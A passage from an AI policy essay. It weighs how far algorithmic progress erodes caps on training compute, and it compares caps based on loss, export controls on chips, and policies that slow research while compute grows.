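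If past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute, algorithmic progress would erode a compute cap more slowly. With threefold gains each year, a 10²⁴ run would after 4.2 years match a 10²⁶ run that uses today's methods. If fixed compute halves r, as Forethought's figures suggest, and research effort grows as before, the yearly gain falls to about 1.7-fold and the match takes 8.4 years. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that there would be less need to ban or monitor research.

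That conclusion is safest for pretraining methods. Scher estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls at least 16-fold a year, and at that rate the cap would last about 20 months. His figure includes distillation, which a cap on new runs would not prevent as long as developers still had access to stronger models trained earlier. A cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about incentives, an estimate based on the historical slowdown at fixed scale therefore overstates how long the cap would hold.

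A cap also has to be low enough to bind. If most of the 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could have trained them legally under any limit above that. For this reason, backslashN worries about plans that would allow public algorithmic progress on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. Josephson similarly argues that regulatory thresholds are hard to set when some gains arrive at any scale. He expects export controls on chips to slow progress without stopping it. His example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on restricted chips, compared with 30.8 million on better ones for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations were scale-dependent, and its developers still had enough compute to use them.

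A limit on loss would apply equally whether a developer reached it with a larger run or a better algorithm, so nobody would need to separate methods from compute or know how gains change with scale. But it would not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, and an inspector can count chips more easily than test every unreleased model on the same secret text. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit.

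### Slowing research while compute grows

The opposite policy is to let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. A proposal called AI 2040 would do this, increasing training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought argues that this would work less well if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because good methods become easier to notice as runs get larger. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, though by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

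Model growth, which adds layers partway through training, shows how this might happen. Its measured gain was 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its developers project 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. If the trend continued to 10³², the gain would be between 5-fold and 8-fold. A company might decide that a 1.55-fold gain wasn't worth the trouble, or agree not to pursue it, but a gain of 5-fold or more would be hard to forgo on a run costing billions.

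If a method that every developer already uses becomes more valuable with scale, a forecast based on the current recipe's scaling law already includes that gain, so it wouldn't undermine the policy. The gains that undermine it come from methods that developers know about but haven't adopted, and from new ones that larger experiments reveal. Restrictions on publishing research might slow the spread of such methods between companies, but they would do less to stop each company from finding the same methods in its own large runs.
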